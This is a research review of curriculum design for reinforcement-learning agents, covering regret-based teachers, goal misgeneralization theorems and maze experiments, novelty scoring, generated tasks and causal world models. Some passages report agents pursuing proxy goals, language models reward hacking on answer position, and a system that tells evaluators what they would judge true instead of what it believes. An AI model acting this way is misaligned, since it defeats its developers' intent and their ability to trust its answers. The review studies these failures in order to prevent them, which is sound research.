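When a student stops improving while its teacher keeps giving it high-scoring levels, it looks like regret stagnation. The PLR students that Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained on the largest Kinetix puzzles fit this pattern, and the levels those students replayed also had low learnability. The researchers didn't establish that the regret was irreducible, and they looked for a cause in the student's network.

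Besides the growing weights and weakening value predictions, they counted how many independent directions the network's internal features varied in, a measure of the variety it represents. This count fell most sharply on the largest puzzles. It is a poor guide on its own, because the best students on smaller puzzles ended with lower counts than the others.

Capping the weights and changing the value predictions improved the students and lowered the positive value loss, so at least part of the high score came from the student and not from the levels. The changes also helped students trained on random levels, so adaptive teaching can't be the only cause of the problem. PLR students without the changes had higher returns than students trained on random levels, even though the PLR students' value predictions ranked outcomes less accurately.

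The benefit grew with longer training. When the researchers extended training on small puzzles from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the ordinary PLR student's return fell, while the modified student's kept rising. In another test, students trained on small, then medium, then small puzzles again. The ordinary student lost much of what it had gained on medium puzzles, while the modified one kept more of it. This evidence all comes from one simulator and one learning algorithm. The paper is also inconsistent about PLR's priority score, which is positive value loss in the analysis but MaxMC in the list of settings.

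Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) give a separate explanation in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. They argue that a student can stall because PPO moves its policy too far after each batch of experience, given how noisy the batch is. The student then keeps jumping around a good policy without settling on it. When they held each new policy closer to its predecessors, students that had stalled on a set of 512 simulated robot bodies began to improve again at once. These students caught up with students trained that way from the start, so their networks had not lost the ability to learn.

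Collecting experience from more parallel copies of the environment makes each batch less noisy. In Kinetix, training with standard settings stalled before 10 billion steps, whereas students trained on more than a million copies kept improving up to a trillion steps. Obando-Ceron and colleagues saw little gain beyond about 2,000 copies, but they held the total at 2 billion steps, so using more copies meant fewer updates. Their changes to the student helped at that scale and with only 128 copies.

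## Whether regret training makes agents learn the intended goal

A student can train without stalling, master every level its teacher provides, and still pursue the wrong goal. In the standard example of goal misgeneralization, a mouse learns to run to the top-left corner of a maze because the cheese is nearly always there in training. When the cheese is in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese require the same moves, so both earn the same reward.

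Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this failure in experiments, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider it more dangerous than incompetence because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas the only risk from an incompetent agent is an accident.

### The coin at the end of the level

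In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The share of coins collected understates the problem, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it kept running right.

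Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described the 2% as preventing the failure, which is stronger than the original wording. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), CoinRun agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also went on to find coins anywhere. Spreading out the goal worked less well in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

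The wrong goal an agent learns is often a means to the intended one. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that agents learn such a proxy goal because it correlates with the true goal in training and is easier to learn. Keys, for example, come up more often than rewards.

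To separate this failure from incompetence, they test whether the agent's path through a new environment is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a policy without any goal. In a small grid world, they put the probability of being an agent at 99.99% for a policy that ran to the goal's old position and at 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

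Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the mouse's problem as a question about levels. Given a true goal and a proxy goal, each a reward function, they ask how well the best policies for the proxy perform under the true goal.

- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with cheese in the corner is one.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible.

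A maze counts as distinguishing even if only some corner-seeking policies miss the cheese. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a mouse that wants only the corner might take either, and half of such mice would get the cheese. Moving the cheese away from the corner doesn't make a maze distinguishing if walls surround the cheese, because every policy then earns 0.

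A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and this share rises to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the student almost never trains on levels that penalize pursuing the proxy but meets almost only such levels in deployment.

### What average return lets through

No training run finds the exact best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that it stops at some policy whose score is within ε of the best, without assuming which one. Write U(π, train) and U(π, deploy) for a policy's average true return over the two sets of levels, with returns between 0 and 1. They prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that satisfies the training standard

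U(π, train) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, train) − ε

and pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where

U(π, deploy) < max over π′ of U(π′, deploy) − βC

The proof constructs this policy:

1. Let π pursue the proxy on every level. On distinguishing levels, choose the version that falls more than C short under the true goal.
2. On non-distinguishing levels, π loses nothing, by definition.
3. On distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1. These make up a share α of training, so its average loss there is at most α, which is no more than ε.
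4. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so its average loss exceeds βC.

If α = 0.001, then 999 of every 1,000 training mazes have the cheese in the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point over those 1,000 mazes, or 0.001 per maze, which is a tenth of the tolerated loss of ε = 0.01. It would still pass if ten of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Suppose that in 90% of deployment mazes the cheese is outside the corner and 20 steps from the mouse. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best return in those mazes is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that ignores the cheese gets 0 in them and loses about 0.88 on average across all deployment mazes.

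The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass. The mouse that goes to the cheese also passes, and which of the two policies training produces depends on which is easier for the network to learn. More accurate training would also help, because with a small enough ε, the single odd maze in a thousand would determine which policy passes.

### What minimax regret rules out

The guarantee for minimax regret runs the other way. Suppose π's largest regret over all levels is within ε of the smallest achievable. Then for every possible set of deployment levels drawn from the level space,

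U(π, deploy) ≥ max over π′ of U(π′, deploy) − ε

The proof is short:

1. The policy's average regret in deployment can't exceed its largest regret on any level.
2. That largest regret is at most ε above the smallest achievable, by assumption.
3. The smallest achievable is 0. The student sees the whole level, so one policy can play each level as well as possible.

In the example, a regret-maximizing adversary can ignore the share of 0.001 and choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 0.98 in those mazes, nearly 100 times the standard's limit of 0.01, so it fails the standard.

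The proof doesn't use the proxy goal or α, β and C. The guarantee therefore covers proxies that nobody has thought of, but only for returns on levels within the level space. A student whose goal differs from the intended one but leads to the same behaviour on all those levels would satisfy the guarantee, and could still go wrong on levels outside that space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that comes within ε of the best on every possible distribution of levels is an approximate minimax regret policy. Other training methods may happen to find such a policy, but they aren't designed to target exactly this set.

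An imperfect adversary weakens the bound. If training ends at an approximate equilibrium where the student is within ε of its best reply and the adversary is within δ of the highest regret, the student's loss in deployment is at most ε + δ. This bound is useful when δ is 0.05, but if the adversary never finds a maze with the cheese elsewhere, δ is about 0.98 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

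The bound also loosens when the student can't see the whole level. It grows by the irreducible regret at the minimax solution minus the irreducible regret on the deployment levels. Adding the hidden-goal T-mazes described earlier to the level space would make this difference 1, and the mouse could then ignore the cheese in every ordinary maze without violating the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by showing the student the entire maze, and they suggest fixing it with a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed.

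### Three small worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds modelled on the games of Langosco and colleagues. Each maze has 13 × 13 tiles, each tile is a wall with a probability of about 25%, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The student earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, or 1 for each chest it opens. The last column shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing before students trained with domain randomization generalized correctly.

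| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same tile | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

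The training generator mixed the two kinds of level, with α ranging from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and with 0 and 1 as baselines. The researchers then tested the trained students on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Every method trained the student for 200 million steps for the two cheese worlds and 400 million for Keys and Chests. Scoring levels roughly doubled the computing time of the regret methods.

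Each regret method used one of two estimates, and both subtract the student's current average return on the level:

- **Exact:** subtract it from the best possible return, which a program works out by finding shortest paths. In Keys and Chests the program has to compare 21,600 orders of collection.
- **Sampled:** subtract it from the highest return the student has ever achieved on that level. This needs no knowledge of the game.

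Students trained with randomization did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored poorly on the true goal and well on the proxy, so they were still capable but pursued the wrong goal. Based on the paper's settings, a training run in the cheese worlds draws about 1.6 million mazes. At α = 0.01, the student in Cheese in the Corner therefore trained on about 16,000 mazes with the cheese placed at random and still misgeneralized.

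Regret teachers increased the share of rare levels in training. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret method generalized correctly at α = 0.01, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three worlds at every positive α tested. At α = 10⁻⁵, the generator produces only about 16 distinguishing mazes per run in a cheese world. ACCEL can make many slightly different copies of each, whereas robust PLR can only replay the originals. Robust PLR with sampled regret was the least robust of the regret methods overall. When the researchers moved the cheese to every free tile of one maze, some students still failed at certain positions, though these maps show one student per setting.

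Longer training only slightly narrowed the gap between randomization and the regret methods. In Cheese on a Dish at α = 0.001, randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods did after 200 million. These longer runs used three seeds per setting.

### When the estimate hides the failure

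In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than domain randomization. Sampled regret relies on the student's best return so far, which is a poor guide on distinguishing levels because chests are scarce there and the student rarely opens all of them by luck. Suppose a distinguishing level has three chests within reach and the student has never opened more than one. The level's sampled regret is about 0, while its true regret is about 2. An ordinary level where the student once opened three chests and now averages 2.5 has a sampled regret of 0.5, so the teacher picks the ordinary level. The teacher with sampled regret did not raise the share of distinguishing levels above the generator's. ACCEL's edits then made matters worse by producing more of the levels that scored high on the biased estimate.

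Scores that depend on a value network may also be unreliable because the network can learn a proxy too. Langosco and colleagues found that the value network of their CoinRun agent predicted higher values at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. A mouse with such a network would expect a reward at an empty corner and get none. Positive value loss counts only outcomes that exceed the prediction, so it could score that maze near 0 when the regret is 0.98. The two estimates that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used avoid this problem because they are calculated from returns.

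Learnability could in principle fail in a similar way. If the mouse never gets the cheese in a maze, its success rate p there is 0, and so is the maze's learnability, p(1 − p). A teacher that selects mazes by learnability would then drop the maze that could correct the mouse, unless the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability or diversity-seeking teachers in relation to goal misgeneralization, so this remains a prediction.

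### Finding levels that training never shows

A teacher can amplify distinguishing levels only if it finds some. At α = 0 the generator makes none, so robust PLR has none to replay. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but not move the cheese out of the corner, so ACCEL failed at α = 0 too.

The researchers then varied what the edits could do. Each version made 12 small edits to a level:

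- **Edits that keep the type of level.** This is the version in the main experiments. It can't create the first distinguishing level, but it can copy one many times.
- **A last edit that redraws the type.** The copy becomes distinguishing with probability α, whatever its parent was. This version did worse, since most copies of a useful level reverted to ordinary ones.
- **A random mixture of both kinds of edit.** Its results fell between the other two.
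- **A last edit that moves the objects freely.** The cheese could land anywhere, and in Keys and Chests a coin toss decided whether keys or chests were plentiful. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimate of regret.

The success at α = 0 shows that a regret teacher can correct a proxy goal that the original training levels never exposed. But the teacher relied on the developer's decision to let the cheese's position vary, and a developer who makes that decision is already close to suspecting that the mouse might learn the position. When the developer doesn't think to make a feature variable, no edit can reach the levels that would expose a proxy goal based on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that other approaches may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and cite work in which an agent asks an expert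 for help in unfamiliar situations.

A regret teacher can succeed even when the generator covers only part of the range of variation. In one experiment, the generator's distinguishing mazes kept the cheese within a square around the corner, while the test mazes put it anywhere. Regret teachers amplified the distinguishing mazes and sometimes prevented the failure. Randomization scored poorly whatever the size of the square.

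### Why minimax return doesn't protect the goal

A teacher that looks for low returns can fail to rule out a mouse that ignores the cheese and seeks the corner, even though that mouse gets a low return on distinguishing levels. A single unsolvable maze, like the walled-off mazes earlier, lowers the minimax standard to a return of 0, which this mouse meets.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by giving robust PLR and ACCEL a score that favoured low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random mazes with corner cheese. The students misgeneralized, but they also failed on ordinary levels, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a general collapse in training than of a capable student with the wrong goal.

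Removing unsolvable mazes would fix minimax return in Cheese in the Corner, at least in theory. A solvable maze takes at most 128 steps, so a minimax policy would have to earn at least 0.999¹²⁷, or 0.88, in every maze, which rules out ignoring the cheese. The same change would not fix minimax return in Keys and Chests. Some mazes there have only one reachable chest, so their best return is at most 1. A student that hoards keys and opens only one of three chests in other mazes could still meet the minimax standard.

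### Which wrong goal a student learns

The theorems don't predict which proxy a student will adopt, which can depend on small details of the input. The input in Cheese on a Dish is a stack of yes-or-no grids, each marking where one kind of object is. In the main experiments, the dish had six identical grids and the cheese had one, which made the dish easier to notice. With one grid each, every method was fairly robust, even at small α. Adding dish grids made randomization much more likely to fail but left the regret methods about as robust as before. The low threshold of 1% in this world and the size of the regret methods' advantage therefore depend partly on how many grids represented the dish.

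Studies of other mazes disagree about which features attract agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. The choices were consistent enough that, in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, one score per object predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

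Agents often kept goals from the earlier stage after training on the later one. Brown and Young also found that a feature the agent already valued hindered it from learning new ones, so reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences significantly. Students that start on ordinary levels, as a regret teacher's students do when distinguishing levels are rare, might therefore acquire a proxy that is hard to remove. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so an agent that still wanted the old one lost no reward. A regret adversary could have put both objects in the same maze, but Brown and Young used fixed training stages without an adversary.

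Language models can pick up the same kind of shortcut. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a typical case, in which models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A.

 Every example was correct, yet the models learned to favour the position. Further training without this bias reversed the shift, but unevenly.

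*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner as a small test bed, with 14,520 possible states and the same mixture of corner and randomly placed cheese.

### When the reward itself is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these corner cases. A regret teacher makes such errors more harmful, because it seeks out the levels where the student falls furthest short of the best score. If the reward is wrong on those levels, the teacher trains the student to exploit the mistake.

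Suppose the developer of Keys and Chests adds a reward of 0.2 per key to help the student learn. On a level with ten keys and three chests, the student has opened two chests and has time either to open the last one or to collect seven spare keys. The keys bring 1.4 and the chest brings 1. A student that opens the chest has a regret of 0.4 under this reward, so the teacher can keep presenting the level until the student hoards keys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example of the same mistake, in which adding even a small reward for a means to the reward for an end leads to very poor performance under the true reward.

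Developers cannot always compute a reward that distinguishes the goal they intend from other goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want it to report what it believes. They can check its answers about those three quantities, but they have no measurements of sunshine. A system that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true earns the same reward as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct during training. Minimax regret training relies on this kind of feedback. If both systems have a regret of 0 on every level the developers can score, the adversary has no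 level that favours the honest one.

Even when the reward is correct, regret doesn't show how much harm an agent does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparing performance with the best possible can't distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. Suppose the best return is 1 on two levels and the student gets 0.6 on both, for a regret of 0.4. With no agent deployed, the return would have been 0.5 on the first level and 0.9 on the second. The student therefore did better than no agent on the first level and worse on the second, but a regret teacher ranks the two levels equally.

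They propose measuring harm against the baseline value, which is the return without any agent. Even a robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, so they add a lower reference point to distinguish minor harm from catastrophe. This is the orthogonal value, the return from a course of events unrelated to what people want. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far the agent's return has dropped from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. With a baseline of 0.9 and an orthogonal value of 0.1, an agent that earns 0.5 has dropped halfway.

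## Whether these curricula supply enough variety for robust agents

Even a teacher with a correct reward and an exact measure of regret can train the student only on levels within the space its designer defined. The 15 × 15 maze has more than 10⁴⁷ layouts, but none of them contains ice, a moving wall or a locked door. A level space can therefore be very large and still lack many kinds of variation, and the guarantee for minimax regret applies only to levels within that space.

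### Many levels with the same lesson

A curriculum can also lack variety within the level space. Suppose a student fails in a maze where its regret is 0.9. Moving a wall that is away from every route to the goal gives a second maze with the same regret, and hundreds of such changes are possible. A teacher that ranks levels by regret alone could fill much of its buffer with near-copies, which ACCEL's small edits readily produce. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list this as one of three known weaknesses of regret scores, along with irreducible regret and poor estimates.

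Near-copies would not be a problem at equilibrium. If a student had mastered one kind of maze but failed at another, the teacher would gain by switching to the second kind, so the pair would not yet be at equilibrium. In practice, the teacher ranks a few thousand stored levels by estimated regret, and training may stop long before equilibrium. Teoh, Li and Varakantham argue in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that regret methods do not guarantee varied experience or convergence, so a teacher should also score levels for novelty.

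Earlier measures of novelty had practical drawbacks. POET compares the parameters of levels, but the same parameters can generate levels that call for different behaviour. Enhanced POET compares how a population of agents ranks on each level, so it needs a population. A third method, DIPLR, compares the student's path through a new level with its path through every stored level, using an expensive measure of distance. Teoh and colleagues instead compare a new level with the student's recent experience as a whole. Their method, CENIE, works as follows:

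1. Keep the most recent state-action pairs from training, up to a fixed number, and discard older ones.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to them. This is a sum of bell-shaped clouds that is dense where the student has often been and thin where it has not.
3. Run the student on a candidate level and look up the density p(x) at each state-action pair x that it produces. The novelty score is the average of −log p(x).
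4. Rank the stored levels once by novelty and once by regret, and turn each ranking into replay probabilities, P_N and P_R. The final probability is αP_N + (1 − α)P_R.

A level's novelty is 0.69 if every pair on it has a density of 0.5, and 4.6 if every pair has a density of 0.01. The score depends on what the student does, so if the student stops at the first obstacle, all levels with the same beginning look alike, whatever lies behind the obstacle.

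Adding novelty also weakens the theory. The earlier limit for PLR, where a random generator supplied a share of the training levels, applies by the same reasoning, with α as that share. At α = 0.5, the guarantee at equilibrium is vacuous. The novelty scores also keep changing with recent experience, so training may have no equilibrium to reach.

Teoh and colleagues added CENIE's novelty measure to robust PLR and ACCEL and trained each method five times. Novelty improved ACCEL in all eight hand-designed mazes and robust PLR in seven. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, it raised robust PLR's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%, about the same as ACCEL's, which novelty did not improve. The size of robust PLR's gain on these large mazes is uncertain, because PLR students had solved 25% of such mazes in the original ACCEL experiments. In car racing, robust PLR with novelty had the best overall score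 on the 20 Formula One tracks.

On the two-legged walker, the researchers also measured how much of the space of states and actions each student had visited. They projected all the state-action pairs onto a plane, divided it into cells and counted the occupied ones:

| Method | Cells visited | Cells visited with novelty added |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ACCEL | 42.5% | 47.6% |

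The projection distorts areas, so these figures are not shares of the original space. They also don't track performance closely. ACCEL with novelty had by far the best returns on the walker, although robust PLR with novelty had visited more cells. Part of ACCEL's improvement with novelty may come from harder terrain rather than greater variety. ACCEL alone mostly replayed easy and moderate terrain, while the version with novelty moved on to challenging terrain during training.

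In car racing, the buffer's total estimated regret was the same or slightly higher when CENIE added novelty to level selection. Teoh and colleagues explain that value predictions are less reliable in places the student has rarely visited, so novel levels tend to have high regret scores. Because the score was positive value loss, some of the estimated regret may be prediction error rather than a real shortfall in return.

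### Varying the task as well as the level

Novelty spreads training more evenly over a space that the developer has already defined. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues widen the space itself by letting the teacher choose the task as well as the level. Their method, ATLAS, represents each task as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which a specified event moves the student to the next stage. The task "go to a ball, then go to a red square" has two steps, and the student earns a reward of 1 for completing the second. The levels are grid worlds with up to six rooms, containing balls, squares, keys and doors in six colours.

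When the generator drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Most made no sense, such as a task to open a red door in a level without doors. Students trained on these pairs learned to solve almost none. Robust PLR and ACCEL chose pairs by estimated regret, which is 0 for an impossible pair, and the share of solvable pairs in their buffers rose to nearly 100%. Their students did far better on random problems and on 150 hand-designed problems.

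The researchers then drew each task only from objects present in the level, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Domain randomization now matched the regret methods, with a success rate of about 92% on the hand-designed problems. The regret methods improved by only 1 to 3 points. The regret teacher's main contribution was therefore to reject impossible pairs, which a better generator could also do. In a larger level space, though, a developer may not know how to write such a generator. Even in this one, choosing only objects that exist doesn't ensure that the student can reach the key to a locked door.

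ACCEL's edits changed the task, the level or both, and removing either kind of edit made the students significantly worse. With the usual 7 to 10 edits per copy, complexity could grow from one room and a one-step task, and students that started there did about as well as the others. Performance fell by about 40% when each copy got only one edit. One edit often can't keep the task solvable in its level, because a new step in the task may need a new object in the level.

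### Levels inside a learned model

Both of these approaches need a simulator. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), Güzel, Jackson and colleagues replace it with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and so can stand in for the environment. Their method, IMAC, has four steps:

1. Record a million steps of play in each of seven Procgen games, on 200 levels per game. The players are expert agents, half-trained agents and agents that act at random.
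2. Train a diffusion model to generate the next video frame from the last four frames and actions. Train a second network to predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. Then freeze both.
3. Start the student from a recorded frame and let the two networks generate the rest of a short episode, typically between 5 and 22 steps long.
4. Treat the starting frame and the episode length as a level. Score it by the size of the student's positive temporal-difference errors, meaning how much better things went than it predicted, and replay high-scoring levels half the time.

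The table gives average returns over three training runs on game levels that were not in the recordings. The first row shows the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings. The second row shows students trained in the world model with random starting frames and lengths.

| Method | CoinRun | Ninja | Jumper | Maze | CaveFlyer | Heist | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without a world model | 5.31 | 4.33 | 3.92 | 4.32 | 3.12 | 2.10 | 4.68 |
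| World model, random levels | 5.36 | 4.33 | 4.11 | 4.62 | 3.02 | 2.19 | 4.55 |
| IMAC | 6.20 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 5.41 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 5.61 |

The world model alone added almost nothing, and in two games it did slightly worse than learning from the recordings. Nearly all of the gain, which ranged from 16% in CoinRun to 41% in Jumper, came from the choice of levels.

IMAC makes UED possible where no simulator is available, but the variety of its levels still depends on the recordings, as Güzel and colleagues acknowledge. It also makes it less safe to assume that the reward is reliable on every level the teacher picks. If the reward network wrongly predicts a coin, the student's return exceeds its estimate, the level's score rises, and the teacher replays the level with the same error. The two networks are frozen, so training doesn't correct the error.

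### Levels written as code

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully have a language model write each level as a Python program. The setting is Craftax, where the player gathers resources, makes tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. Earlier curricula for Craftax could choose only the random seed, which sets the layout of the terrain. A program can also give the player equipment at the start, change the rules of combat and set a goal. The method, DiCode, repeats this cycle:

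1. Choose a parent level that the student solves at least half the time and whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, favour levels with high learnability.
2. Give the language model the parent's description, the student's success rate on it and the student's record in the full game, and have it describe a new level.
3. Have it write the program, and discard programs that fail to run.
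4. Train on a mixture of new levels, replayed levels and the full game, which always receives 20% of the simulation.

One early level gave the student enhanced equipment and ready-made workstations for crafting iron armour. After the student mastered it, the model wrote a variant with a larger goal and without this help.

After 2 billion steps, DiCode students had an average return of 48.55 on unseen worlds across eight runs. The best baseline, a student that played the full game in a new random world each episode, averaged 41.59. PLR, Sampling For Learnability and domain randomization did no better than this training without a curriculum, which suggests that choosing among terrain layouts was not enough. DiCode students crafted iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline. They defeated a gnome warrior, a later enemy, in 15% of episodes, compared with 0% for every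 baseline.

The researchers then removed parts of the method, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no parent level and no information about the student | 41.12 |

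The last version could still generate programs of every kind, but it did no better than training without a curriculum. A wider space helped only when the teacher used the student's results to choose from it. Choosing the parent at random reduced performance only slightly on average, but success against the gnome warrior fell to 0.6%.

The game engine still limits what a program can contain, because the language model can rearrange the game's mechanics but can't create new ones. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) describes a curriculum for Craftax that doesn't use a language model.

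### Choosing tasks for language models

Researchers also use these ideas when the student is a language model. *SPADE* (2026) adapts PAIRED to work without a separately trained antagonist. One language model, given different prompts, acts as both designer and student. The designer writes an environment as a program, along with a hint of a few sentences. The student attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the difference between the two returns is the regret estimate. If the student succeeds only with the hint, the environment is at the edge of its ability. If it succeeds both times, it has mastered the environment, and if it fails both times, the environment is probably too hard.

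A student that used the hint perfectly would never do worse with it, but real models sometimes do, and the estimated regret was sometimes negative for smaller models. The attempts with and without the hint also start from different random layouts, which adds noise. If a hint reveals something the student had no way to discover, such as a random password, the estimate stays high even though there is nothing to learn. This is another case of irreducible regret.

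*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) chooses among categories of reasoning problems by success rate instead. The model attempts each problem several times, scoring 1 or 0. The training algorithm subtracts the average score p from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly that attempt changes the model. Its average size is

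[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is largest for problems that the model solves half the time. The curriculum favours categories where the average size is large, so it ranks individual problems in the same order as learnability does, but its score falls more slowly for very easy or very hard problems. A problem solved one time in ten gets 60% of the highest score, compared with 36% under learnability. The method can only redistribute training among existing problems, whereas *SPADE* creates new environments.

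### What an agent must know to adapt to changes

These methods add variety without a target for how much is enough. One way to set a target is to ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with every change of a certain kind. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis.

They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence which others, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others. It might fix the variable at one value, or flip it from on to off. A mixture of interventions applies one of several, each with a set probability. The theorem assumes the following:

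- The agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables.
- The agent knows which mixture is in force.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.

For almost all such environments, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact at δ = 0. For small δ, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links.

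The proof infers unknown probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a hidden switch is on with unknown probability p. The agent can bet on it, winning 1 if it is on and 0 otherwise, or take a guaranteed 0.3. Now suppose we force the switch off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The bet is then worth (1 − q)p, so the best choice changes when (1 − q)p = 0.3. If an optimal agent stops betting at q = 0.5, p must be 0.6. An agent with δ = 0.03 might stop too early or too late, so we could conclude only that p is between 0.54 and 0.66.

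The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that repeating the argument further up the network recovers the causes of the switch, then their causes. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret decision for any of these shifts, and for other utilities that depend on the same variables. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change the environment, such as robots and agents in mazes.

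### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that

P(success of the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best policy)

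for every goal of depth up to n. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomize, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's choices then determine the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.37 at n = 5. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes provably reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

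The proof again relies on either-or choices. An agent's first action can commit it to one of two goals. The first requires that a certain action lead to state s′ in at most k of the next 50 attempts, and the second requires that it do so more than k times. A good agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice changes at k = 30, the action leads to s′ about 60% of the time. The proof needs only n such goals, not all goals up to that depth.

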